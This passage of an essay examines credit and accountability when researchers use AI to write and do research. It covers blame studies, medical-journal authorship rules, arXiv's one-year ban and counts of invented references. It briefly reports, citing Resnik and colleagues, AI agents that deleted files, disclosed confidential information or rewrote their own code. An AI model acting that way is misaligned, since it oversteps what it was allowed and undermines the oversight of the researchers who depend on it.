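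The wrong figure could also have come from either place. If it was in her own leaflets, she has been misinforming patients for years, and she is more to blame than in the other two versions.

### What later studies found

Research since 2024 supports the claim about credit more firmly than the claim about blame. In *Can ChatGPT be an author?*, Formosa, Bankins and colleagues asked 602 people about an author who had low, medium or high levels of help with a short novel, from either a person or an AI system. The more help the author received, the less authorship participants assigned to them. Whether the help came from a person or an AI system did not affect these ratings. Responsibility for the work also fell as help increased, which counts against the idea that blame holds steady. But novels rarely cause harm, and people may judge a harmful article more strictly.

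People also think it wrong to take unearned credit even when doing so takes none from a human writer. *Not All Authors Are Equal* (Brake, Lee and Friedman, 2026) reports five experiments with 1,705 participants about a poet who enters a contest with a poem they did not write, without saying so. In the first three, participants thought it worst to take the poem from a little-known poetry blog and saw little difference between taking it from a friend and taking it from ChatGPT. Their condemnation grew with the amount copied.

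The evidence on blame is mixed, partly because AI may now make more of the decisions. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) includes scenarios in which one party tells another to make money, and the second decides on its own to hack bank accounts. Participants put more blame on whoever did the hacking, human or AI. A user may therefore receive less blame when an AI system chooses harmful means itself. This finding applies only partly to writing, because the user both gives the instruction and publishes the result.

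Blame can also shift from the machine to people. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) examines how mock jurors reassign fault from generative AI systems, and likens its concept of "blame leakage" to the moral crumple zone. Under authorship rules, a machine can't answer for a work, so readers who might have blamed the machine may blame the author instead.

People who use AI tend to divide credit and blame in their own favor. According to *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, students with open access to ChatGPT were more likely to claim credit for correct answers and blame the AI for wrong ones. Having them reflect on their own choices reduced this bias. A theoretical paper, *Owning what one did not make* (2026), predicts that users who feel they had little influence over a work will also feel less obliged to explain it, although their duties stay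 the same. If so, the people least able to answer for a text may also be the least inclined to, and a rule cannot rely on their sense of ownership to make them check it.

### The objection that authorship was always shared

The asymmetry between credit and blame seems to rest on the assumption that writers once earned their credit alone and that AI has taken some of it away. Uebel and Hamamra (2026), in *Authorship After Generative AI*, call the self-sufficient author a Romantic myth. They argue that creativity has always depended on archives, infrastructure and other people's labor, and that the myth hides this. In their view, generative AI exposes how fragile the myth was rather than causing a crisis of authorship.

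This weakens the argument about credit. If the pharmacist's handwritten article already relied heavily on the scientists who tested the insulin, the people who wrote the leaflets and the teachers who trained her, then she never had full credit to lose. The results of Formosa and colleagues support this, since participants also gave authors less credit when the help came from humans. Authors who use AI may lose credit simply because they had help, which is more common now that AI has made it easier to get.

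But when a human helps, the credit an author loses can go to the helper, such as an editor or research assistant who is named in the acknowledgments or joins the byline. When a model helps, the credit the pharmacist does not deserve has no obvious recipient. The people who wrote the model's training texts are too many to name, and the software does not benefit from recognition. Some of the credit therefore goes to no one, and the achievement gap that Danaher and Nyholm describe remains even if authorship was always shared.

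Uebel and Hamamra regard "AI authorship" as a category mistake, since a statistical system cannot be held to account or defend its claims in an exchange of reasons. They therefore insist that identifiable humans remain answerable for what AI systems help to write, however many contributors there were and however opaque the technology. The responsible human must then answer for everything but can claim only part of the credit. *What Makes Creation Human?* (Cao, 2026) describes AI users in this position as "losing on both sides."

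Cao's remedy is a stricter test of human contribution, based on whether a person's reasons changed the direction of the work. Counting prompts or keystrokes is not enough, because a person can enter many prompts and still only choose among options the system offers. One question Cao suggests creators ask themselves is what kind of AI output they would reject even if it were technically fluent, and why. The pharmacist with the two-sentence prompt probably has no answer, but a pharmacist who threw out three drafts because they left out patients without a refrigerator does. The second pharmacist deserves more credit, even though the model wrote every sentence she kept.

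### One byline for two facts

The pharmacist's byline would be the same on all three versions of her article. This works well for a reader with a complaint, because she is the right person to contact each time. But it would mislead an employer judging her writing or knowledge in at least one case. Removing her name from the chatbot's version would avoid the false claim to credit but leave the reader with nobody to contact. A single byline cannot accurately show both credit and accountability when a person has all of one and little of the other.

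Researchers already accept part of this mismatch. Senior scientists can be listed as authors on papers they did not write, because they guided the project and vouch for its integrity. *Authorship without writing* (2025) argues that using a language model, even to generate complete drafts, can resemble senior authorship under specific conditions. The conditions matter because a senior author who neither guided nor checked the work is a gift author.

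Udo Schuklenk, who has edited the journal *Bioethics* for a quarter of a century, thinks journals should stop trying to report credit. In *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship* (2026), he writes that some people now send him two or three article-length manuscripts a week, and that editors have no reliable way to find out who wrote them. He thinks a journal needs only a guarantor who vouches for the claims and sources and faces professional consequences if either proves false. He would leave it to funders and hiring committees to investigate who deserves credit, if they care. His proposal gives readers what they need, but a hiring committee usually knows less than the journal about how a paper was written, and it will go on counting bylines.

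The alternative is to publish more information beside the name. Porsdam Mann and colleagues would require authors to state whether, how and why they used a language model, and to submit the prompts and the resulting text as an appendix. Authors would not have to disclose small uses, such as generating a title. Robert Braun, a researcher at the Institute for Advanced Studies (IHS) in Vienna, has proposed a more detailed scheme. According to IHS's *Nature essay on AI, authorship, and responsibility*, his CRediT-AI framework would specify where AI had shaped each human contribution and keep responsibility with people. Screenwriters instead have a contract that gives the human writer full credit.

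Disclosure relies on authors knowing what they did, but *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) found that users misremember which work they created with AI and which without it. A log kept during the work would be more reliable than a statement written at the end.

Earp and colleagues note that the asymmetry could discourage people from acknowledging that they used AI, since doing so lowers their credit without reducing their blame. *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which recipients judged senders harshly when they knew AI had written a message. When nobody told them, they assumed a human had written it and thought well of the sender.

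## Medical journals: AI cannot be an author

Medical journals do not let someone take the credit for a paper and leave others to answer for it. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many journals follow, joins credit and accountability in its definition of an author. According to ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author is someone who has done all four of these things:

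1. contributed substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analyzing or interpreting its data
2. drafted the paper, or reviewed it critically for important intellectual content
3. approved the final version
4. agreed to be accountable for every aspect of the work, by making sure that someone properly investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity

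The criteria for authorship are contribution, drafting, approval and accountability. Someone who only ran the research group or edited the prose belongs in the acknowledgments. Accountability requires an author to get questions resolved, but not to know all the answers. A surgeon can meet this criterion by promising to take any question about the statistics to the colleague who ran them, though ICMJE expects her to know which colleague that was.

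Under ICMJE's rules, the people who did the work decide which of them qualify as authors. Editors do not rule on this, and if co-authors cannot agree, the journal should ask their institution to investigate. This relies on someone having a reason to object, such as a junior researcher whose name is missing.

### From ChatGPT as co-author to Section V

Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026) report in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* that several journals published papers naming ChatGPT as a co-author soon after its release in November 2022. Editors' organizations reacted within months. The World Association of Medical Editors (WAME) issued recommendations on January 20, 2023, which Zielinski, Winker and colleagues (2023) revised in May as *Chatbots, Generative AI, and Scholarly Manuscripts*. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) published its position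 on February 13, and the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) changed its recommendations the same year.

All three organizations concluded that a chatbot cannot be an author. COPE (2023) reasoned that software cannot take responsibility for a paper and, because it is not a legal entity, cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright. WAME found that chatbots fail the ICMJE criteria, particularly those for approval and accountability. Both objected that a chatbot cannot take on an author's obligations, not that it cannot contribute to a paper or draft one.

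WAME also said that authors who have a chatbot draft text should report the prompts they used. If the chatbot did part of the research, they should also give the date and time of each query and the version of the tool. They have to check that the cited sources support the chatbot's statements and look for opposing views it may have left out.

In January 2026, ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI, Section V, to its recommendations and revised its guidance on scientific misconduct. The new section's opening part, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, tells authors not to list AI as an author or cite it as one. Humans are responsible for the accuracy of anything they produce with AI. Authors, reviewers, and editors should disclose which tool they used and for what purpose. Authors do this in both the cover letter and the paper, describing writing help in the acknowledgments and the use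 of AI for data analysis or figures in the methods.

ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* warns that failing to disclose AI use may call for corrective action and "may be construed as misconduct in some circumstances." ICMJE does not list the circumstances or set a penalty, whereas the preprint server arXiv bans authors for a year over unchecked AI output.

Journals have largely adopted the same rules, whether or not they took them from ICMJE. *Artificial intelligence policies in neurology journals* (2026) examined the author instructions of 100 leading neurology journals as of July 2025. Of these, 97 barred AI from authorship, 96 required disclosure and 93 allowed AI help with writing, but only 14 cited ICMJE. The journals differed more on what AI may produce, with 77 accepting AI-generated content and 37 accepting AI-generated images.

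Some journals go further for particular kinds of article. In *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026), a report of a panel discussion among editors, *JAMA*'s representative said the journal prohibits authors from using generative AI to draft opinion articles and letters, where readers presumably want the author's own opinion.

### Does a human become responsible because a machine cannot?

ICMJE gives its reasoning in a few sentences, which amount to this:

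1. Authors must be able to take responsibility for a work's accuracy, integrity and originality.
2. Chatbots cannot do that.
3. So chatbots should not be authors.
4. Therefore humans are responsible for any submitted material that involved AI.

Step 3, the bar on AI authors, follows from steps 1 and 2, but step 4 does not. If a machine cannot be responsible for an error, it may be that no one is, as Matthias argued about machines that learn. Even if someone always is, it does not follow that this is the person who submitted the paper rather than the company that built the chatbot.

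Step 4 makes more sense as a condition of publication. By submitting a paper, authors agree to be accountable for it and so take on the kind of duty to explain that Kiener describes, but submitting it doesn't give them the knowledge they would need to fulfill that duty.

Resnik and colleagues give a better reason for holding the user responsible. If a three-year-old breaks a plate in a gift shop, the child caused the damage but is too young to be morally responsible for it. The parent can be responsible, because the parent is a moral agent, had a duty to supervise the child and helped cause the breakage by not doing so. Someone who sets an AI research agent to work has a similar duty. On this account, people are responsible because of something they did or failed to do, so their responsibility extends only as far as supervision could have helped. A parent who was holding the child's hand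 when the plate broke is much less responsible.

Critics have also attacked step 1. Resnik and colleagues consider the objection that authorship does not require responsibility at all. They reply that someone must be responsible when a result cannot be reproduced or an image looks fabricated. That shows that a paper needs a responsible human, but not that every author has to be one. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2023) lets a co-author who died before publication stay in the byline if the estate agrees. The surviving authors then answer readers' letters. A journal could in principle list software on the same terms.

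The comparison with a dead author is limited because the dead author earned the credit and, while alive, could have refused to sign. Resnik and colleagues point out that journals require authors to consent to publication, and they argue that only a being with values and preferences can validly consent. They believe current AI systems also lack the understanding and motivation that moral agency requires, though they accept that some philosophers have a less demanding standard and that future systems might meet the stricter one.

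In *AI and Responsible Authorship*, Pennock argued that a scientific author's main job is to authorize a paper as a fair account of the evidence, and that writing the text comes second. Like the comparison with senior authors, this view makes the machine's contribution matter less.

### One question and an approval

Suppose a geriatrician asks an AI research agent with access to a hospital database whether older patients who start taking a sleeping pill fall more often in the following month. The agent chooses which patients to compare, writes the code, runs the analysis and drafts a paper. Two weeks later she reads the draft in an evening, changes the title and approves it. Resnik and colleagues open their article with a researcher much like her.

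Read strictly, the criteria exclude her. Her one question was an idea for a study but hardly a design, and she did not collect, analyze or interpret any data. Reading a draft and liking it is not critical review. She approved the paper and can agree to be accountable for it, but an author must meet all four criteria. She belongs in the acknowledgments, and so does a head of department who gives a postdoc a topic and approves the result, but in that case the postdoc is an author. Here the agent did the postdoc's work and cannot be named as an author, so the paper has no author, and the criteria do not cover that case.

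On a lenient reading, she easily meets the ICMJE criteria for authorship. Conceiving the work is one way to meet the contribution criterion, and the question was her idea. ICMJE wants everyone who meets that criterion to have the chance to meet the others, so that nobody can deny a colleague authorship by withholding the draft. Her evening's reading then counts as review, and she can quickly approve the paper and agree to be accountable for it.

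She will usually choose the lenient reading, because she applies the criteria herself. Nobody else worked on the paper, so nobody has a reason to complain about the byline.

Now suppose the database gives the date a nurse entered each fall, which can be days after the fall happened. The agent treated this as the date of the fall, so some patients who fell before taking their first pill appear to have fallen afterwards. A colleague at another hospital suspects this and writes to the journal.

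The answers to the four questions are then mixed. The paper names a real person with a hospital address. She knows how nurses record falls, so she could have found the wrong dates, but only by opening the data. She could not have judged the statistical model without help. She cannot explain why the agent chose that date or what else it assumed. She can have the agent repeat the analysis with the right dates, though she would still be relying on the system that made the mistake. If the result disappears, the journal can retract the paper, and her hospital may investigate how she produced it.

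She would have met the contribution and drafting criteria on any reading if she had spent a few more days on the work, told the agent to leave out patients already taking sedatives, opened fifty patient records and found the problem with the dates. An editor could not tell from the byline how much she had done.

### Duties for people who use research agents

Resnik and colleagues call this the "no eligible authors" problem. One proposed solution is to name the agent as the author and thank the human in the acknowledgments. Resnik and colleagues would instead have the human do more, from the start of the project and at each important decision. If it is too late for that, she might still audit the data, propose another interpretation or reproduce an experiment. They consider this less than ideal, and researchers may add token work at the end just to qualify as authors. But late work isn't necessarily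 token work, since an audit of the geriatrician's data could have exposed the wrong dates.

They assign three duties to a researcher who uses such an agent:

- *Oversight.* She should stay engaged throughout and treat the agent as if it were a graduate student who will make mistakes and need criticism.
- *Disclosure.* She should state what the agent did, for example whether it designed the experiments, and give its name, version and training data. The statement should be easy to find and in plain language.
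- *Accountability after publication.* She should answer questions from scientists and the public, share data and code, correct or retract the paper if necessary, and respond to allegations of misconduct.

Some people will object, much as Matthias did, that so much supervision defeats the purpose of an agent that works alone. Resnik and colleagues reply that speed should not come at the expense of accountability and rigor, and they cite cases in which AI agents deleted files, disclosed confidential information or rewrote their own code. They think some routine work, such as screening molecules, may eventually need less oversight.

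A harder objection is that a professor can supervise a graduate student because she usually knows more than the student, while the geriatrician knows more than the agent about hospital wards but probably less about statistics. Telling her to be more careful does not help her with the part she cannot follow. The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Science Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* summarizes an essay that suggests research institutions may need new staff, such as specialists in validating AI. Hiring such specialists looks more promising. A statistician who checked the agent's model line by line would have contributed to the analysis and, if she also reviewed the draft, could be listed as an author. She could then answer the questions that the geriatrician could not.

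Resnik and colleagues are strictest about misconduct. If an agent fabricates data or plagiarizes, they hold the human user morally responsible. They admit this may seem harsh, since people don't usually hold the head of a laboratory fully responsible for what a student did. They respond that leaving no one responsible would be "morally indefensible." But finding a responsibility gap intolerable does not prove that there isn't one, and ICMJE's argument has the same weakness.

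They have a stronger argument in US federal rules, which allow a finding of research misconduct against someone who acted recklessly, even without intending to deceive. Two of them have argued elsewhere that using AI for research without reviewing its output is reckless. The geriatrician did read the draft, so she might count as only negligent. If she had audited fifty records and missed the one that was wrong, she would probably be neither reckless nor negligent. Resnik and colleagues say that charging a scientist over what an agent did would be unprecedented, and that institutions would first need clear guidance on how to tell recklessness from negligence.

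### What authors use and what they declare

Authors have to tell editors when they use AI, since editors cannot see it for themselves, but most who use it do not. The largest study, He and Bu's *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (2025), examined 5,114 leading journals and more than 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025. About 70% of the journals had an AI policy in January 2025. Of these, 3,556 required disclosure, 27 banned AI and 2 allowed its use without disclosure. By October, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure.

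He and Bu used a statistical method that estimates how much of the text in a large group of papers came from AI. The estimate rose steeply from 2023 onward, about as fast in journals with an AI policy as in those without one. Nearly all the policies allow AI help with writing and ask only that authors declare it, so there was little reason to expect them to reduce its use. He and Bu acknowledge this in their discussion, although their paper's title treats the result as a failure. They also did not know when each journal had introduced its policy, and some policies may have been too recent to affect the papers they studied.

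They had the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023, and only 76 of these disclosed AI help with writing. The disclosure rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in early 2025, when the estimated proportion of AI content was about 40 times that rate. Two-thirds of the papers that disclosed AI use were in journals with an AI policy. Since about 70% of all the journals had one, this gives no sign that a policy made authors more likely to disclose.

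The 0.1% is probably too low, because He and Bu looked for disclosures only in the methods and acknowledgments, and some journals ask authors to put them in a separate section before the references. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) counted those too, in a study of 1.8 million articles. It found no declarations from 2015 to 2022, one in 2023, and a rising share after that. Most were in articles published by Elsevier, which asks authors for a separate statement on generative AI.

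Other researchers have counted declarations in single fields or publishing groups. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* covers the first seven months of 2025, and *Lexical Diffusion* covers one ophthalmology journal. AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals*, studied manuscripts at submission, before acceptance. *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) reports a similar count for the *JAMA* group. For comparison, *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) examines two computer science conferences, ICLR (machine learning) and EMNLP (language processing).

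| Papers | Share declaring AI use |
|---|---|
| 75,172 papers in leading journals, all fields, since 2023 | 0.1% |
| Engineering articles, 2024 | 1.1% |
| Engineering articles, 2025 | 3.7% |
| 2,046 articles in medical education journals, 2025 | 2.5% |
| 633 articles in one ophthalmology journal, January 2024 to May 2026 | 4.4% |
| Manuscripts submitted to *JAMA* Network journals | 3.3% |
| 25,114 manuscripts submitted to 49 BMJ Group journals | 5.7% |
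| EMNLP conference papers | 40% |
| Papers submitted to the ICLR conference | 64% |

AlFayyad and colleagues compare their 5.7% disclosure rate with earlier studies that put AI use at between 28% and 76%. *Variability in Journal and Publisher Policies on Artificial Intelligence Use* (Kelly, Neuner and Sabharwal, 2026) cites an even wider gap in orthopedics, where detection software found AI-generated text in nearly 90% of publications while disclosure remained extremely low. Neither comparison is exact, because researchers who report using AI in a survey may not have used it for the paper in question, and detection software makes mistakes. Many journals also exempt grammar and spelling checks, so some authors who used AI had nothing to declare. But even if only a quarter of the authors who submitted to BMJ Group journals had used AI in ways that required disclosure, more than three in four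 of them would not have disclosed it.

Shigeki Matsubara, a Japanese obstetrician, suggests some reasons for this in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing* (2026). He points out that journals do not explain how a disclosure affects their judgment of a manuscript, so authors may fear that a polished paper will be rated lower if they admit they had help. The rules are also vague. Journals may require disclosure for "editing" but not for checking grammar, and the two are hard to tell apart. Even honest authors may not know what to disclose. In *Generative AI in Publishing*, one of the editors observed that after many exchanges with a chatbot, authors can struggle to separate their own reasoning from its contribution.

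The computer science figures suggest that authors disclose more when a conference makes it routine. EMNLP's checklist includes a question about AI, while ICLR lets authors write their own statements, and neither conference enforced its policy strictly. BMJ Group had also made disclosure compulsory, so the requirement alone doesn't explain the difference in rates. Computer scientists may have less to fear from admitting they use AI.

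Many of their disclosures contain little information, though. One statement appeared word for word in 95 ICLR submissions. It says that a language model helped with rephrasing and grammar, and that the authors take full responsibility for the content. It includes everything a disclosure is expected to include, but the text, including the declaration of responsibility, was evidently copied rather than written to describe what each group of authors had done.

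Given these results, ICMJE's threat of a misconduct charge has little force. The editors on the panel relied on authors to be honest and identified no reliable way to catch those who were not. Resnik and colleagues accept that authorship rules have always been hard to enforce, but argue that this never made ghost authorship acceptable. They are right about the ethics, but a rule that most authors can break without consequences will not help an editor find the papers that need a closer look.

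### ACM drops the declaration for writing

The 2023 policy of ACM, the computing society, allowed authors to use generative AI if they fully disclosed it, and advised anyone in doubt to disclose. It exempted ordinary spelling and grammar tools, but ACM warned that the exemption would need updating as the difference between those tools and generative AI blurred.

ACM dropped the distinction in 2026. *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools*, from SIGCSE TS, an ACM conference on computing education, quotes the revised policy. Authors no longer have to disclose that AI helped them write. If AI helped with the research itself, such as study design, data generation, coding or analysis, they must describe this in detail in the methods section. All named authors are accountable for any problem in the paper, whether a person or AI caused it. ACM can reject the whole submission, or retract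 the paper if it is already published, and impose further penalties. The conference considers invented references grounds for rejection without review.

The change loses information that authors were mostly withholding anyway, and it removes their reason to lie about it. The geriatrician would not have to mention that an agent wrote her prose, but she would have to explain that it chose the patients and ran the analysis, which is what her colleague at the other hospital needed to know. Penalties also become easier to apply, because an editor can establish that a reference does not exist without finding out who or what made it up.

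ACM's rule works less well when the writing is most of the research. A review article's contribution is selecting and interpreting earlier studies. If an agent helps with this, an author might call it writing help, while a reader would call it analysis. The reader has the better case because the policy covers any aspect of research directly relevant to the conclusions, but the author still has an excuse for not disclosing the agent's work.

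*ACM's New AI Policy Is Almost Right* (2026), a blog post by a general co-chair of ACM's 2027 conference on recommender systems (software that suggests products or films), argues that ACM should go further and drop special disclosure for research too. The co-chair expects people in ten years to laugh at the idea that anyone confessed to using AI for code. The post also raises a serious problem with the policy ACM has kept. When agents run a whole project, the researcher may know the inputs, the outputs and how the system was set up, but not every decision in between. A paragraph in the methods section would then be about as informative as a note that the researcher had used software.

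The proposed remedy is a detailed provenance record, including the prompts, the data the agent considered, the code changes, the failed runs and the discarded results. The author advocates automated research and admits in the post to not being neutral. An AI system wrote most of the post, which took about an hour including proofreading, and the author takes full responsibility for it. Taking responsibility is credible here because the author works on the subject and can tell whether the text is right.

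A log would not have given the geriatrician that kind of knowledge, but it would have shown which date the agent used for each fall, and her colleague could have looked it up without waiting for her.

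## arXiv: a one-year ban for unchecked AI output

Since May 2026, arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science, has threatened to bar authors for a year if their paper contains plain signs that nobody checked what an AI system wrote. This is easier to prove than a failure to disclose AI use. Medical journals require that disclosure but can rarely prove that an author left it out.

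arXiv has operated since 1991, and it exists to share research quickly and without charge. Its moderators are volunteers with expertise in the subject. There are nearly 300 of them, and they handle about 1,000 papers a day, according to 澎湃新闻 (2026), a Shanghai news site relaying a report in *Nature*. They judge whether a paper belongs in its category, is properly prepared and might interest researchers. They do not referee it, so arXiv depends on authors to have checked their own work.

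But authors benefit from posting even work they have not checked. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, points out in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) that in computer science and AI a complete paper on arXiv can be an accomplishment in itself.

arXiv had already made it harder to post. In late 2025 it stopped taking review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had passed peer review elsewhere. In January 2026, as Gault (2026) reports, it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, where an academic email address had previously been enough. An endorsement helps show that an author is a real person, but not that she has read her own paper.

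### One strike

Dietterich (2026), who then chaired arXiv's computer science section, announced the ban in a post on the social network X on May 14. He began with an existing arXiv rule that everyone who signs a paper as an author takes full responsibility for its contents, however they were produced, including any errors, plagiarism or bias from an AI tool.

The ban covers far fewer errors than authors are responsible for. It requires "incontrovertible evidence", in Dietterich's words as quoted by Research Information, that the authors did not check what a language model generated. His examples were references to works that do not exist and chatbot remarks to the user, such as an instruction under a table of made-up data to "fill it in with the real numbers from your experiments". arXiv bars the authors for a year and after that takes their papers only if a reputable peer-reviewed venue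 has accepted them. An author who makes an honest mistake in a proof is responsible for it but is not banned.

Dietterich's reason is that such evidence means arXiv "can't trust anything in the paper". He told Nature that people who miss such simple things are probably missing others. This inference is sound for someone who worked alone but weaker for a paper with several authors, because a false reference in the introduction is weak evidence that somebody else's measurements are wrong.

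Before arXiv imposes the ban, a moderator must document the problem and the section chair must confirm it. The author can then appeal. Dietterich described these steps to the news site 404 Media, in remarks that Slashdot reproduced, and said that one offense was enough for a ban. arXiv also uses software to identify suspect papers, and readers can report papers that got through.

Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, gave CERN Courier (2026) a milder account in July. He said that barred authors can ask for reinstatement after the year, and that arXiv will require peer review before submission "in a number of cases", typically until the author has submitted three peer-reviewed papers. Dietterich had announced the requirement without exceptions or an end date. The difference matters a great deal to someone starting a career, because a preprint loses most of its purpose if it has to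 pass peer review first.

It is unclear how often arXiv uses the ban. 澎湃新闻 reports that arXiv barred a batch of authors in May over invented references, but gives no number.

### Five authors and one false reference

Suppose five people write a paper on forecasting floods. A hydrologist supplies river measurements, a statistician designs the model, a programmer runs it, a professor plans the project and a doctoral student writes the introduction. The student asks a chatbot for a study of flood warnings in Bangladesh and pastes in the reference without looking it up. No such study exists. A reader reports the false reference, the moderator and the section chair agree, and arXiv bars all five authors for a year.

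All five are named on the paper, and any of them could have found the error by searching for the reference's title online. The student can explain how it happened and remove the reference in a minute. So the first three of the four questions have good answers, but the penalty falls on four people who did nothing worse than trust him.

In a blog post on the ban, the political scientist Scott Gehlbach writes that an author must have verified every claim, number and proof in a paper, including those that co-authors contributed. That means running the code, checking the proofs and reading the works cited. Authors who already do this have nothing new to fear from the ban. Few members of a large physics collaboration could meet Gehlbach's standard, which is stricter than that of the medical editors, who let a surgeon refer a question about statistics to the colleague who ran them.

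A better argument for joint liability is that barring only the guilty author would give the other four little reason to check the references and would let the team decide whom to name. The professor could blame the student even if she had pasted in the reference herself, making him the moral crumple zone, whereas she gains nothing by blaming him if arXiv bars everyone.

Even under joint liability, nobody may check the paper, because each of the five can assume that another has done it. But one careful reader is enough to protect them all, and a larger team is more likely to include one. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, found that the rate of invented references fell sharply as team size increased. That fits the argument, although their data predate the ban and small teams may differ in other ways, such as experience.

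If arXiv barred people for any error, it would be seriously unfair to specialists. The hydrologist cannot judge the statistician's model, and a year's ban for a flaw in it would punish her for something she had no way to find. arXiv mostly avoids this by limiting the penalty to crude evidence, such as a reference to a nonexistent study or a chatbot's remark left in the text, which she could notice without knowing statistics. She has a real grievance only if the student added the reference after she approved the draft. She could have insisted on seeing the final version, but many people don't.

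arXiv makes two exceptions. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that co-authors are jointly responsible only if they all consented to be listed, and that adding someone without their knowledge is misconduct, which arXiv would generally refer to the institutions concerned. Nor would it suspend a collaboration of thousands. It would let the collaboration find the member who posted the paper without clearance and impose the main penalty, though arXiv might suspend that person too. A collaboration that clears papers internally can investigate who bypassed the process. Five colleagues have nobody neutral to do that, which is some justification for treating them differently.

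The length of the ban is a separate dispute. In Times Higher Education's *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?*, Jim Miller, an economist at Smith College, compares the offense to one that deserves a "speeding ticket" and says that relying on a chatbot for references does not make someone a deceptive scholar. People on X called him a fraud for saying so. He is right about deception, but arXiv has no referees to catch what authors miss, so it has a reason to exclude careless authors as well as dishonest ones. His objection is stronger for the hydrologist than for the student. A shorter ban for co-authors would still give them a reason to check.

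### How many references are invented

Zhao and colleagues, who include arXiv's founder, Paul Ginsparg, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to August 2025. They searched for each title in two large databases of scholarly work, used a language model to remove references to things like news articles, and looked up the remaining unmatched titles in Google Scholar. Some real works fail such a search because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, so the researchers took the rate of failed matches from before ChatGPT as a baseline and attributed only the rise above it to AI.

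| Collection | Invented references as a share of all references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology preprints) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social science preprints) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (journal articles) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. Nearly two-thirds of the August total came from journal articles, though press reports have sometimes placed all of these references on preprint servers. Peer review does not remove many of them. Zhao and colleagues tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references that were later published in journals, and estimated that 85.3% of the invented references remained after publication.

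The share of arXiv papers in which up to a tenth of the references could not be matched rose by 3.6 percentage points over the period, while the share in which at least half could not be matched rose by only 0.1 points. Most of the offending papers therefore look like the flood paper, with one or two invented references among many real ones.

Other studies give lower figures. Topaz and colleagues, writing in *The Lancet*, found about 51 invented references per 10,000 PubMed Central papers in late 2025, according to a summary by Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University. Zhao and colleagues' rate for the same collection works out to roughly 1,400 per 10,000 papers, at about 51 references per paper.

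Much of this gap probably comes from the methods. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) explains that the *Lancet* team checked only references with a DOI or PubMed ID, the codes that identify published articles. A reference invented by a chatbot may have neither. Zhao and colleagues consider their figure a lower bound, but it would be too high if authors have also begun citing more real works that the databases lack. The true figure for journals is probably between the two.

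Studies that confirm cases by hand find even fewer, and count only those they can prove. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) covers every paper from six language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, with about 740,000 references. It identifies about 300 papers with at least one invented reference and treats this number as a minimum.

*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) shows that automated checks can be unreliable. Its first version flagged 939 references in 50 survey papers on AI as nonexistent, but none proved to be invented when checked again against the surveys' source files. The new check found 13 invented references among 9,012 (0.14%), 11 of them in just two papers. Nine of the 13 combined a real work's subject with invented authors and an altered title or venue. Software that compared author names caught only two of these nine, and someone had to read the entries to find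 the other seven.

### Enforcing the ban and getting around it

The flood paper is easy to judge once somebody has reported it, but judging thousands like it is not. Richardson doubts that arXiv can adjudicate every paper with an invented reference and answer the appeals. If it punishes only a few, he argues, authors will have little incentive to check. If arXiv banned authors for one in fifty such papers, the average penalty would be about a week's ban per paper. Some people would accept that rather than spend an afternoon checking every reference list. A year's ban may frighten people more than the average suggests, though, and Dietterich told Nature that arXiv was publicizing the penalty as a deterrent.

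Software could find suspect papers with little effort, but the 939 false alarms show why a person must confirm each case before anyone is barred. Gathering the evidence arXiv needs takes human time, which arXiv lacks. Its moderators have not been looking specifically for invented references. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv had rejected and found that, by August 2025, 2.2% of the references in them were invented, several times the rate in accepted papers. Even so, they estimate that 78.8% of invented references got past moderation.

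Supporters expect the ban to work mainly against paper mills, companies that sell places in the byline of ready-made papers. Anna Abalkina, a research integrity campaigner at the Free University of Berlin, welcomed it as a measure against them. Dietterich also blames paper mills for some of the AI-generated content. But a paper mill can run its reference lists through a checker before selling the papers, so it may adapt more easily than the flood paper's student.

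Natalie Khalil, who founded a company that sells AI-assisted peer review, objected that banned researchers will post elsewhere. Dietterich replied that this is no reason for arXiv to host their work, and that platforms need to cooperate. He is right that each server may set its own standard, but the ban doesn't help a reader who finds the same unchecked paper on another site.

The ban's main weakness is that it catches only crude errors. Tay tested 100 references from Consensus and Undermind, two AI tools that cite real papers they find by searching. The checking software flagged seven, all of which were real works with faulty details. He warns that such tools can still cite a real paper for something it does not show, which is much harder to detect. As authors switch to these tools, invented references will become rarer, and their absence will be weaker evidence that anyone read the paper.

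The geriatrician whose agent used the wrong dates would not face arXiv's ban, because her references are real and her prose is clean. Richardson has the same doubts about policing fabricated and nonsensical content, because arXiv's staff need far longer to confirm it than to confirm that a study is missing.

Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that the difficulty lies more in testing and installing tools than in a shortage of them, because the tools soon go out of date as AI systems improve and authors react.

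### Two papers a month

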